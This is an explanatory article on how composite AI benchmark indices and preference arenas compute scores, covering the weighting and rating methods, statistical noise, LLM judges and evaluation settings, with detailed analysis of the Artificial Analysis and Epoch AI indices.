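# Composite benchmark indices and preference arenas for frontier AI models, and how evaluation settings change their scores

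## What a composite index is and what goes into a score

A composite index combines an AI model's results on several benchmarks into a single number. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. GPQA Diamond, for instance, consists of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and a model's score is the share it answers correctly. An arena instead ranks models by people's votes. Voters see two answers to the same request, without knowing which model wrote which, and choose the better one. In both kinds of ranking, frontier models, the most capable ones at a given time, are often only a few points apart. How much such a gap matters depends on how the organisation behind the ranking calculated the scores and ran the tests.

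### Why one benchmark is not enough

A benchmark is saturated when the best models all score so close to the maximum that the differences between them are smaller than the measurement noise, so it can no longer distinguish them. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, several frontier models score above 90, according to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), and the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 no longer report an MMLU score. (The same paper cautions that a developer may also drop a benchmark because of its cost or for marketing reasons.) GPQA lasted longer, but *RIP classic benchmarks*, from the non-profit research institute Epoch AI, now counts it as clearly saturated. Epoch AI estimates that a benchmark usually lasts one to three years. Harder tests delay saturation less than their makers hope. Stanford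 HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) records a gain of 30 percentage points in one year on Humanity's Last Exam, which its makers designed to be difficult for AI.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, estimated how saturated 60 text benchmarks were. They divided the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores by the standard error of that gap to get a ratio R, then computed exp(−R²), which approaches 1 as the gap shrinks relative to its standard error. The result was 0.7 or more, their threshold for high saturation, on 29 of the benchmarks.

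That count depends on how the index treats the number of questions. Akhtar and colleagues replaced this number with its square root, so that 198 questions count as 14, to keep a few very large test sets from dominating the results. If the best model scores 90% on such a benchmark and the fifth-best scores 87%, their index is 0.94, which is very high saturation. With all 198 questions counted, it would be 0.42, which is moderate. When they made that change across the whole sample, just 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of five saturation bands, although the order of the benchmarks barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.92). The order is therefore more trustworthy than the count of 29. Age and a small number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation, but the effect of question count is partly built into the formula, since more questions mean a smaller error.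 Benchmarks with secret test questions were not visibly less saturated, but only four of the 60 had them.

A benchmark can also be too hard to tell models apart. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, point out that the first GPT model and its successor GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, though GPT-2 is much more capable. The other weakness is limited coverage. Readers can learn little from a coding test about a model's ability in law or biology, and they can't compare two models on a benchmark that only one has taken.

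Arenas grew out of a slightly different problem. In May 2023, *Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) introduced a platform where users vote on chatbots' replies, because people ask chatbots open-ended questions and it is very hard to write a program that grades the replies. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and the services that sell access to them, dates the first version of its index to January 2024. By the time of its *AI Review 2024 Highlights*, the index was an average of four benchmarks: MMLU, GPQA Diamond, the mathematics test MATH-500 and the coding test HumanEval. None of the four is in the current version. The Epoch Capabilities Index followed in October 2025. Epoch AI created it because of saturation, according to its *2025 impact report* (2026).

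### Three ways to reach one number

The simplest method is to take a weighted average of the benchmark scores, with weights that sum to one. Artificial Analysis does this. A model that gains five points on a benchmark with a weight of 10% gains half a point on the index, no matter how difficult that improvement was. The method is easy to follow, but someone has to choose the weights, and every model needs a score on every benchmark. A saturated benchmark adds nearly the same amount to every leading model's index score, so the organisation has to replace saturated benchmarks from time to time. Index values from before and after a replacement are not directly comparable.

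A latent-ability fit starts from the idea that scores are symptoms of something nobody can observe directly. Truong and Koyejo (2025), in *AI Measurement Science*, compare a test score to the height of the mercury in a thermometer, which people trust as a measure of temperature because they understand how heat expands mercury. Educational testing has a theory that plays this part for exams, item response theory, which estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together. Ho and colleagues applied the idea to whole benchmarks, and the Epoch Capabilities Index uses their equation:

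score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is a slope that sets how sharply scores on this benchmark rise with ability, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all the known scores. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%. With a slope of 1, one more unit of ability raises that to 73%, but going from three units above the difficulty to four raises the score only from 95% to 98%. The flat ends of the curve represent saturation. Epoch AI likewise notes that on its own index, a wide range of abilities corresponds to almost the same score when scores are close to 0% or 100%.

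Because the fit estimates how difficult each benchmark is, it can place two models on one scale even if they have taken different benchmarks, provided enough other models have taken benchmarks from both sets. The fit assumes that one number describes a model's ability. Ho and colleagues say that this assumption is false and that they adopted it for simplicity.

Arenas record wins and losses, so they have no scores to average. The Bradley-Terry model assigns each competitor a single strength, fitted to make the observed votes as probable as possible. Chatbot Arena began with the Elo system from chess, which adjusts two ratings after each game, so the results depend on the order of the games. By December 2023, LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) had reported a switch to Bradley-Terry, which uses all the votes at once, to get steadier ratings and better confidence intervals.

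A Bradley-Terry fit uses the same S-shaped curve as the ability fit, but it compares a model with another model instead of with a benchmark. Neither scale has a natural zero. Adding 100 points to every rating in an arena would change no prediction, so the organisation has to fix a reference point by convention, for example by assigning a set value to one model, called the anchor. An index can also combine methods. One component of Artificial Analysis's weighted average is itself a rating from pairwise comparisons judged by language models.

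### From one question to a score

All three methods take the individual results as given, but the evaluator makes a choice at almost every step between asking a test question and scoring the answer.

To test a model on a GPQA Diamond question, an evaluator must choose a prompt and a temperature, and evaluators choose differently. Artificial Analysis' prompt, described in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, contains no worked examples and asks the model to end with a line such as "Answer: A". Epoch AI has the model reason step by step before it answers, and leaves the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a user's message) empty. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token (a word or piece of a word) is. Artificial Analysis sets it to 0 for non-reasoning models and 0.6 for reasoning models unless the developer recommends something else, whereas Epoch AI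 keeps each model's default.

Many current models also have a reasoning effort setting, which controls how much they reason before they answer. Rankings often list the same model several times at different settings, as with GPT-5 (medium) and GPT-5 (high) in Epoch AI's data. A token budget limits how much a model can generate. Artificial Analysis allows non-reasoning models 16,384 output tokens and reasoning models as many as their developer permits. A model that reaches the limit while still reasoning doesn't give a final answer.

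The request now goes to an API provider, the company whose servers run the model. If anyone can download the model, the provider is often not its developer, and two providers can run it on different hardware with different software. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* ranks providers' bugs and instabilities as the largest source of evaluation errors, especially for new models. Artificial Analysis retries a failed request up to 30 times and withholds results compromised by persistent failures.

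A model answers a GPQA question in one reply, but in an agentic benchmark it works through many turns, running commands and reading the results. To do this it needs a scaffold, which is software that supplies the tools, passes messages back and forth and decides when to stop. On AA-Briefcase, a benchmark of office work, Artificial Analysis lets a model take up to 500 turns on an isolated computer with no internet connection, and stops any command that runs longer than 20 minutes. A slower machine gets less done within such a time limit, so the hardware can affect the score.

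The final step is grading. For multiple-choice questions, the grader can be a short program that looks for the final "Answer: X". If Artificial Analysis's program doesn't find one, it tries eight looser patterns. Epoch AI gives no credit for an answer in the wrong format. As a result, Yi-34B-Chat, an older open model, averaged 15% on GPQA Diamond, where random guessing among four options would average 25%. Such a score reflects the model's ability to follow the format more than its knowledge of science. Open-ended answers usually go to an LLM judge, a language model that decides whether the reply matches the official answer. Code goes to automatic tests, which have their own settings. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis raised the time limit in its grader for the coding benchmark SciCode from 60 to 300 seconds because slow but correct programs had been failing.

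The evaluator repeats this for every question, often several times, and averages the results. The average is called pass@1, the share of tasks that the model solves in a single attempt. Two careful evaluators can still get different scores for the same model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024, had an announced score of 65% on GPQA Diamond, but Epoch AI measured 55%, give or take 3 points, over 16 runs. Epoch AI attributes the gap to the evaluation settings but cannot tell which one caused it, because evaluators often do not publish their prompt and temperature.

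### How much of a lead is noise

Even with identical settings, a score contains chance. If each answer is simply right or wrong, the standard error of a score p on n questions is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

as Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out. For 77% on 198 questions this gives √(0.77 × 0.23/198) = 0.030, or 3 percentage points. The customary 95% interval reaches 1.96 standard errors to either side, so it runs from about 71% to 83%. Halving the error would take four times as many questions.

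The formula treats the 198 questions as a random draw from a much larger pool of similar ones, so it describes how well the score reflects the model's skill at that *kind* of question. A second source of chance is that the model may answer the same question differently on another run. *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for such statistics, notes that two runs of one model can differ in score by more than the published gap between two models. Repeats reduce only this second source. In Miller's worked example, with questions evenly spread from impossible to trivial, four answers per question halve the variance, and no number of repeats can remove more than two thirds of it. Counting repeats as extra questions also understates the error. Liquid AI's *GPQA Diamond* describes a set-up with five attempts per question, or 990 answers in all. Putting n = 990 into the formula would shrink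 the error to 1.3 points, which is far too small because there are still only 198 different questions.

A comparison of two models has to allow for the errors in both scores. If each score has a standard error of 3 points and the models answered separate sets of questions, the difference has a standard error of √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2 points, and a lead must exceed 8 points to pass the usual 95% test. Miller recommends giving both models the same questions and comparing their results question by question, since the same questions tend to be hard for different models. If their results have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference falls to 3 points and the required lead falls to about 6.

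Averaging over benchmarks reduces error more. An index of nine equally weighted benchmarks, each with an independent error of 3 points, has an error of 1 point. But averaging doesn't cancel errors that the benchmarks share. For example, a faulty provider or a tight token budget can lower a model's score on all nine.

Arena ratings need a different translation. On the Elo scale, a model that leads another by d points should win a share of

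1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

of their contests, leaving ties aside. A lead of 20 points means 53%, close to a coin toss. A lead of 100 means 64% and one of 200 means 76%, the figures that *Chatbot Arena compares chatbots side by side* (2023) also gives. In March 2026, Stanford HAI reports, the best models of Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI stood at 1,503, 1,495, 1,494 and 1,481. By the formula, voters would prefer the first of these to the fourth about 53 times in 100. It would take roughly 1,200 direct votes between two models to distinguish 53% from an even split, and a popular arena can collect that many. A 20-point lead may thus be statistically secure and still make little difference to anyone who uses the models.

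Leaderboards add a further distortion, because readers look at the top. Suppose ten models are equally good and each score carries an independent, normally distributed error. Some will be lucky, and the luckiest comes first. The expected value of the highest of n such errors, in units of the standard error, is

n ∫ x Φ(x)^(n−1) φ(x) dx

where φ is the bell curve and Φ the share of it that lies below x; this is a special case of a formula in John D. Cook's *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022). For two models the integral comes to 0.56, for five to 1.16 and for ten to 1.54. With a standard error of 3 points, the leader of ten equal models would on average score 4.6 points above its true level. Shared questions soften the effect, since part of the luck is then common to all: at a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, the expected excess is 3.3 points. The same calculation applies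 to a developer that tests ten equally good versions of one model and publishes only the best result.

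## The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

The Intelligence Index is a weighted average of nine benchmarks, on a scale from 0 to 100. Artificial Analysis introduced the index's current structure in v5.0, in October 2026. Version 5.0.1 followed in November and changed the grading of one physics benchmark. By early December, the company's website used the label v5.0.2. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1*, a leaderboard page with that label, lists Terminal-Bench 4.1, which has the same 66 tasks as version 4.0 but updated programs for checking the answers. That swap may be the only change in v5.0.2. The weights and rules below are those of v5.0.1.

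### Nine evaluations in four categories

Knowledge Work, Coding, Science and General each supply a quarter of the index.

| Category | Evaluation | Weight | Tasks | Repeats | Scoring rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge Work | AA-Briefcase v1.1 | 15% | 91 | 1 | Elo rating from rubric results and pairwise comparisons, rescaled to 0–1 |
| Knowledge Work | AutomationBench-AA | 5% | 657 | 1 | Share of objectives completed; zero if the model violates a guardrail |
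| Knowledge Work | GDP.pdf | 5% | 100 | 5 | Share of attempts that meet every criterion |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | 132 | 3 | Weighted rubric score; zero if any blocking check fails |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | 66 | 3 | pass@1; every test must pass |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 15% | 70 | 3 | pass@1; every test must pass |
| Science | CritPt v2 (Hard Subset) | 10% | 40 | 5 | pass@1 |
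| General | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 15% | 3,000 | 1 | Accuracy (10%) and 1 − hallucination rate (5%) |
| General | HLE-Diamond | 10% | 1,000 | 1 | pass@1 |

AA-Briefcase tests models on office work from long projects. According to Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026), experts from companies such as Google, McKinsey and Boston Consulting Group spent months writing its tasks. The model has to find evidence in nearly 2,000 files, including exports with thousands of emails and Slack messages, and then produce a spreadsheet, presentation or memo. AutomationBench-AA, from the software company Zapier, tests whether a model can carry out a routine job across simulated business apps such as Gmail and Salesforce without breaking anything. GDP.pdf, from the data company Surge AI, tests close reading of long professional documents.

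In the Coding category, FrontierCode tests whether a model can make a change to a real open-source project that a maintainer would accept. The company Cognition built it with maintainers of such projects. Terminal-Bench covers command-line work such as system administration, data processing and model training. A related benchmark in the Science category uses the same format for research workflows in five fields, from the life sciences to engineering. CritPt consists of research-level physics problems.

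AA-Omniscience measures a model's factual knowledge on 42 topics and whether it declines to answer when it lacks that knowledge. HLE-Diamond is a cleaned-up selection from Humanity's Last Exam, with 500 questions that mainly need reasoning and 500 that mainly need knowledge.

In six of the nine evaluations, which together make up 70% of the index's weight, the model uses tools over many turns. In all four benchmarks of the 2024 index, the model completed each task in a single reply.

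### From nine results to one number

AA-Omniscience supplies two terms, so the index is a sum of ten:

Index = 100 × (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₁₀s₁₀)

Each s is a result between 0 and 1 and each w is its weight.

The ten results use different units, even where all of them are percentages. AutomationBench-AA gives partial credit for a half-finished job, while GDP.pdf gives no credit for an answer that meets all criteria but one. This choice can change the order of models. When Artificial Analysis added AutomationBench-AA in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with 68.5% on the partial-credit score, which the index uses, followed by Grok 4.6 with 66.7%. By the share of jobs finished completely, Astra led with 41.6%, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 32.1%.

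AA-Omniscience contributes to the index through accuracy, weighted at 10%, and 100% minus the hallucination rate, weighted at 5%. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that the model did not get right, so a model lowers it by declining to answer. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* reports results for two older models on an earlier set of questions. Gemini 3 Pro Preview had an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%, while Claude Opus 4.5 had 43% and 58%. At today's weights, Gemini would earn 0.10 × 54 + 0.05 × 12 = 6.0 index points, and Claude would earn 0.10 × 43 + 0.05 × 42 = 6.4. Claude would score higher despite its lower accuracy because it declined to answer more often.

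A model that declined every question would get 5 of the 15 available points. A more realistic model might get half the questions right, get a quarter wrong and decline the rest. Guessing on one of the declined questions would raise its expected index score only if the guess had a better than two-in-three chance of being right. Under the benchmark's own headline figure, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones and is not part of the index, the threshold would be one in two.

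AA-Briefcase enters as an Elo rating, which has no natural maximum, so Artificial Analysis rescales it:

s = clamp((Elo − 500)/2000)

The clamp sets anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1, so a rating of 500 or below gives s = 0 and a rating of 2,500 or above gives s = 1. The anchor, GPT-5.5 at medium reasoning effort, has a fixed rating of 1,000, which gives s = 0.25, or 3.75 index points at a weight of 15%. A lead of 100 Elo points adds 100/2000 = 0.05 to s, or 0.75 index points.

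A model would need to gain 5 percentage points on FrontierCode or 7.5 on Terminal-Bench to add the same 0.75 points. This equivalence depends on the width of the Elo range, which the company chose. With a range of 1,000 instead of 2,000, a lead of 100 Elo points would count twice as much. The company reserves the right to change the range as models improve.

Artificial Analysis freezes a model's AA-Briefcase rating when it adds the model to the index, so that old index scores don't change with every new competitor. As a result, two models added months apart keep ratings based on different sets of opponents. Raschka (2026) notes that the website shows the current rating, not the frozen one, so a reader who recomputes the index from the published components can get a slightly different total. The difference is likely to be small, since a change of 20 Elo points changes the index by 0.15.

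### How AA-Briefcase gets its rating

The rating combines rubric checks, comparisons of analytical quality, and comparisons of presentation. Each rubric check is a pass-or-fail question about one submission, such as whether it reached the right conclusion from the right files. In each comparison, a judge looks at two models' submissions for the same task and picks the better one or declares a tie.

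The company did not simply count finished tasks because every model would have scored near zero. Artificial Analysis reports that at launch, Claude Fable 5, the best model at the time, passed every rubric check on only 3% of tasks, and no model scored above 50% on 31 of the 91 tasks. Comparisons still distinguish models when all of them fall short. To put the rubric results on the same scale, the company converts them into artificial head-to-head matches between models.

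A plain Bradley-Terry fit makes no allowance for a careless judge. If judges sometimes pick the worse submission by mistake, the better model wins less often than it should, and the fit underestimates its lead. Since September 2026, Artificial Analysis has used an extension called Crowd-BT, which adds a number η (eta) for the quality of the judge. In the standard form of Crowd-BT, the probability that a judge prefers submission A to submission B is

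η × p + (1 − η) × (1 − p)

where p is the ordinary Bradley-Terry probability that A beats B. A judge with η = 1 gives the ordinary model back. At η = 0.5 the verdicts are coin tosses and carry no information about the submissions. The company estimates η separately for each kind of comparison from past AA-Briefcase judgments. The rubric matches need no such correction, because a fixed rule decides them.

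Suppose, for illustration, that η is 0.95 and one model wins 85% of its comparisons with another. A plain fit puts the two models 301 Elo points apart. Crowd-BT solves 0.95p + 0.05(1 − p) = 0.85, which gives p = 0.89 and a gap of 361 points. For a model that wins 60%, the gap grows only from 70 points to 79. The correction therefore widens the gaps between models, especially those already far apart, but barely changes their order. This agrees with the company's statement that ratings shifted while the ranking largely held. The wider gaps still affect the index, where the extra 60 Elo points in the first case amount to 0.45 points.

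The judges are language models, in two panels of three. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview grade the rubric checks, and Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash make the pairwise comparisons. For each verdict, the company samples a single judge from the panel, and it balances the sampling so that each judge gives a similar share of the verdicts.

Artificial Analysis says it uses a panel to reduce bias towards submissions from a judge's own model family. Sampling a single judge takes only a third of the calls that a full vote would. This makes each verdict noisier, but the noise shrinks over many checks and matches. A given rubric check always goes to the same judge, so if Gemini is stricter than the others, every model faces that strictness on the same checks. On Harvey LAB-AA, a legal benchmark outside the index, all three judges grade every criterion.

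### What "identical conditions" means

Artificial Analysis says it evaluates all models under identical conditions. The temperatures (0 or 0.6), output caps and retries described earlier apply to every evaluation, and a person reviews any question that fails all 30 retries.

The agentic evaluations also limit the number of turns or steps a model may take: 50 on AutomationBench-AA and CritPt, 500 on AA-Briefcase, FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench, and 1,000 on Terminal-Bench-Science. AA-Briefcase, FrontierCode and CritPt run in Stirrup, the company's own open-source scaffold. The two terminal benchmarks run in another scaffold, mini-swe-agent, with its default settings. By default, mini-swe-agent stops any shell command after 30 seconds, so a model has to run longer computations in the background. It also never shortens or summarises the transcript, which disadvantages models with smaller context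 windows.

These rules give every model the same tasks, instructions, scaffold and grading procedure. To keep conditions the same on GDP.pdf, Artificial Analysis extracts the text itself and supplies it with page images, whereas Surge AI sends the raw file to the provider's own document reader. Artificial Analysis argues that document readers are product features rather than part of the model, and that differences between them would distort the comparison. Its approach tests models more fairly, though a customer who uploads a PDF gets the model and the document reader together.

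Other conditions differ from model to model. Developers can recommend a different temperature, and they set the maximum output of their own reasoning models, so some models can reason for longer than others on the same question. The index also lists many models at several reasoning effort levels. Even with equal turn limits, the cost per task varied about 800-fold at the launch of AA-Briefcase. FrontierCode and the terminal benchmarks also have time limits, so a model on a slow service completes fewer turns.

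Of the 1,000 questions in HLE-Diamond, 272 include a picture. A model that can't accept images receives only the text of these questions, but Artificial Analysis still grades it on all 1,000. If such a model could have answered 40% of the picture questions correctly with the pictures but answers none correctly without them, it loses 11 percentage points on the benchmark and 1.1 points on the index. Whether that is unfair depends on how the score is used. The loss reflects a real limitation for someone who wants to know what a product can do, but it doesn't measure how well the model reasons over text.

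### Weights set by hand

Artificial Analysis sets the weights by judgment rather than by formula. It gives each category 25% and decides how to divide that among the evaluations, so the weights reflect its view of which abilities matter. VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index* quotes the researcher Aravind Sundar, who saw an earlier revision as a shift from recall to "economically useful action".

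Other reasonable weights would give different totals. In Raschka's snapshot of 2 November, Mistral Large 4 has an official total of 26.0, with category scores of 40.6 for Knowledge Work, 18.9 for Coding, 13.0 for Science and 31.7 for General. If Knowledge Work and General each counted for 30% and the other two for 20% each, the same answers would give a total of 28.1.

An evaluation's effect on the ranking also depends on how widely the models' results are spread, so its printed weight can understate or overstate that effect. AA-Briefcase has a weight of 15%, but the current gap between Claude Sonnet 5.5, in first place with 1,811 Elo points, and Claude Opus 5, in fifteenth with 1,653, is worth 1.2 index points. Terminal-Bench has a weight of 10%, but the gap of 19.2 percentage points that Artificial Analysis reported in September between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol is worth 1.9 index points.

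The choice of tasks can also change the spread of scores. For the hard subset of CritPt, the company left out 30 of the 70 problems. Seven frontier models had solved all 30 in all five attempts. If two models both solve those 30 and one solves four more of the remaining 40 than the other, their scores differ by 5.7 percentage points on the full set and 10 on the hard subset. CritPt kept its 10% weight in the index, but leaving out the easy problems nearly doubled its effect on the gap between these two models.

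Artificial Analysis uses a more systematic method for its indexes of single professions, such as law or finance. It weights each capability by how often it appears in real tasks of that field, drawing on a taxonomy of work activities. The general index does not cover a single field whose tasks one could count, so deriving its weights in a similar way would be difficult. The company concedes that the general index has limitations and may not apply to every use, but is confident that no other metric is a more useful synthesis for comparing language models. Readers with a particular use in mind can look at the component results instead.

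### English, and mostly text

The tasks are in English and mostly text. GDP.pdf and HLE-Diamond also involve images, and on AA-Briefcase some models can view images of their own work. Raschka cautions that the index does not fully measure multimodal or multilingual ability.

Artificial Analysis replies that it tests visual reasoning, speech and other languages separately. Its Multilingual Index covers 16 languages, including English, Hindi, Swahili and Burmese, with about 400 multiple-choice questions per language from a multilingual version of MMLU. The questions involve no tools or files, so a good score is weak evidence that a model can handle a long office project in Hindi. The Intelligence Index covers long office projects, but no component of either index tests them in Hindi.

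### Few tasks behind much of the weight

A single question counts for much more in some evaluations than in others. HLE-Diamond and CritPt each make up 10% of the index, but HLE-Diamond has 1,000 questions and CritPt has 40. Terminal-Bench-Science makes up 15% and has 70 tasks, so solving one task in all three attempts adds 0.21 points to a model's index score.

Model rankings can rest on little evidence, as they do at the top of the Terminal-Bench 4.0 leaderboard. Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* lists Kimi K3.1 Pro at 67.2%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 65.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra at 64.1%. Each model attempts 66 tasks three times, so these scores represent 133, 129 and 127 successes out of 198. The six-success gap between first and third place changes the index by 0.3 points.

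The standard formula for the error of a score gives a rough estimate for the whole index, assuming that a model gets half of every component right, that the errors are independent, and that AA-Briefcase adds none. The index's standard error is then about 1.5 points if repeated attempts remove no noise, and about 1.1 points if they remove as much as in Miller's example of questions of evenly spread difficulty. FrontierCode, CritPt and the two terminal benchmarks together have half the weight but contribute around 95% of the variance. If two models take the same tasks and their results have a correlation of 0.5, a lead needs to be between 2 and 3 index points to pass the usual 95% test.

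Partial credit on FrontierCode should make the true error somewhat smaller, and the unknown error in AA-Briefcase makes it larger. The leaderboard gives AA-Briefcase ratings an interval of about ±10 Elo points, or less than ±0.1 index points. For Code2Video-AA, another of its Elo benchmarks, Artificial Analysis says the interval reflects only which comparisons were sampled and leaves out variation between tasks or runs. If the same holds for AA-Briefcase, where each model attempts each task only once, the printed interval is too narrow to show how the model would do on a different set of 91 tasks.

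Gaps between the top models are often smaller than 2 or 3 points. In September 2026, under v4.3, the six leading models scored 53, 53, 51, 50, 48 and 47. The difference between the first and the sixth is probably real by this standard, but the order of adjacent models is uncertain.

The numbers of tasks are probably small because the tasks are expensive to run. At launch, Claude Fable 5 cost more than $31 per AA-Briefcase task, or over $2,800 for one run of the benchmark. The company has also traded some precision for relevance, since long tasks resemble the work people want from these models more closely than a thousand short questions do.

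### Judges from the families they judge

Both AA-Briefcase panels consist of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, whose models are also ranked on the leaderboard. If each judge slightly favours its own family, the panel spreads that bias across the three companies. Meta, Alibaba and Kimi also have models near the top of the leaderboard, but they get no such benefit because they have no judge on the panel.

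A judge's bias towards its own model family would have only a small effect on the index, however. Suppose one judge picks its own family's submission 60% of the time against an equally good rival from an outside company, and the other two judges are neutral. The favoured model then wins 53.3% of its comparisons, which is worth 23 Elo points or 0.17 index points. The leaderboard can't settle whether such a bias exists. Ten of its first fifteen entries are Claude models, which is consistent with bias in the Claude judges, but OpenAI also has a judge on each panel and has no entry in the first fifteen. Claude's strength in presentation could also come from checking how its work looks. At launch, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 looked at images of their work an average of 21 and 12 times per task before submitting, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did so about 0.1 times.

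Only AA-Briefcase, which makes up 15% of the index, is graded by panels. A single OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, grades GDP.pdf, AA-Omniscience and HLE-Diamond, and its successor, GPT-6 Luna, applies the rubric on FrontierCode. These four evaluations make up 45% of the index. Programs alone grade the remaining 40%.

Relying on a single judge is less worrying when the judge has little discretion. On HLE-Diamond, it only checks whether an answer matches the official one, and on GDP.pdf, it checks one criterion at a time and is not told which model wrote the answer. FrontierCode's rubric gives the judge more discretion, although part of the grade comes from tests.

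The company offers three pieces of evidence in its defence. It chose GPT-5.6 Luna as the checker for HLE-type questions after comparing candidates' verdicts with human ones. When it replaced the graders of three evaluations in August, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that scores rose slightly and rankings stayed largely the same, although the update also changed a fourth evaluation. It also tested the Harvey LAB-AA panel for self-preference and found minimal bias. That test used different judges on legal rubrics, so it is only indirect evidence about pairwise comparisons of slides and memos, where taste matters more.

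### Private tests and the company's position

A developer that knows the test questions can train its model on them. Artificial Analysis (2026) has been moving weight to private test sets, with the stated aim of preventing such gaming. Evaluations with secret questions or answers had 45% of the weight in v4.3. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* now marks AA-Briefcase, AutomationBench-AA, FrontierCode and AA-Omniscience as private. Together with CritPt, which the company counted as private in v4.3, they have 60% of the weight.

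Secrecy reduces the risk but does not remove it, because Artificial Analysis has to send the private questions to the developer's servers to test a model that runs only there. The developer doesn't receive the answers or the rubrics, but it could in principle keep the questions.

The other drawback is that outsiders can rerun only the public 40% of the index. They have to trust the company for the rest, so its commercial position matters. In a June 2026 talk, transcribed in Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape* (2026), one of its founders called it an independent benchmarking company and listed recent launches at which Nvidia, Anthropic and Google had referred to its results. Developers thus publicize the company when they do well on its tests, and it needs their cooperation for work such as evaluating models before release. Some of the benchmarks it runs also come from businesses with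 their own interests, such as Cognition, which sells a coding agent. DeepLearning.AI's article on the January revision discloses that Andrew Ng, who founded that education company, has invested in Artificial Analysis.

These ties are not evidence that anyone has skewed a score, and a ranking that readers suspected of favouritism would soon be worthless to the company. The company addresses the concern mainly by publishing its prompts, grading rules, judge models and a history of changes, and anyone can download the Stirrup scaffold. For AA-Briefcase, it has also released a fifth project, which does not count towards the score, to show what the tasks and grading look like. Outsiders can use this material to check the method, but not the results on the 91 private tasks.

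## The Epoch Capabilities Index

Unlike the Intelligence Index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) doesn't require every model to be tested on every benchmark. Epoch AI collects each model's available scores, from its own tests and other people's, and fits one equation to all of them. The fit determines how much each score counts, so nobody assigns weights to the benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Overview* links to public code, so outsiders can rerun the calculation, but not the private tests behind some of the scores.

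Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set the record of 174 in November. Earlier in the year, GPT-6 Astra had led with 166, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 162.

### Linking models that took different tests

Suppose an older model has taken only an easy benchmark, A, and scored 80%. A newer model has taken only a hard benchmark, B, and scored 50%. Nobody can compare these two scores directly, but a third model has taken both tests, with 90% on A and 20% on B. The ECI equation turns this overlap into a comparison:

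performance = 1/(1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

As before, C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and α its slope. Solved for capability, with s for the score, the equation becomes

C = D + ln(s/(1 − s))/α

If both slopes are 0.1, the older model's 80% on A puts its capability 13.9 points above A's difficulty. The third model's 90% on A puts it 22.0 points above A's difficulty, and its 20% on B puts it 13.9 points below B's difficulty, so B is 35.8 points harder than A. The newer model scored 50% on B, so its capability equals B's difficulty, which makes it 22 points more capable than the older model.

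This comparison depends heavily on the third model. If it had scored 15% on B instead of 20%, the gap would be 25 points. One shared model also isn't enough to estimate the slopes, which the example assumed. In practice, the fit uses many shared models. Ho and colleagues' data set had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs.

### Difficulty and slope

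Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the slope with two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. A model with a capability of 150 is 4.6 points above that difficulty, so the exponent is 0.08 × 4.6 = 0.37 for WeirdML and 0.21 × 4.6 = 0.97 for ARC-AGI. This gives expected scores of 59% and 72%. A model with a capability of 140 has expected scores of 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI.

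A model needs about 35 more points of capability to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI's steeper slope means that it separates models near its own difficulty well but soon saturates, while WeirdML separates models less sharply over a wider range. Ho and colleagues interpret the slope as a measure of how much a benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. If all tasks are about equally hard, models go from failing nearly all to solving nearly all within a short stretch of the scale.

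### The Bayesian fit

Epoch AI used to calculate the index from a single best-fitting value for each capability, difficulty and slope. In 2026, it switched to a Bayesian fit, which produces a range of plausible values for each. It made the change to get better-justified uncertainty estimates and to compare models directly, according to *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026).

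A Bayesian fit needs a rule for how likely each observed score would be if the capabilities, difficulties and slopes were known. Epoch AI uses the beta distribution, which covers exactly the range between 0 and 1. If μ is the score that the equation predicts, the observed score follows

Beta(μκ, (1 − μ)κ), with κ = (1 − 4σ²)/(4σ²)

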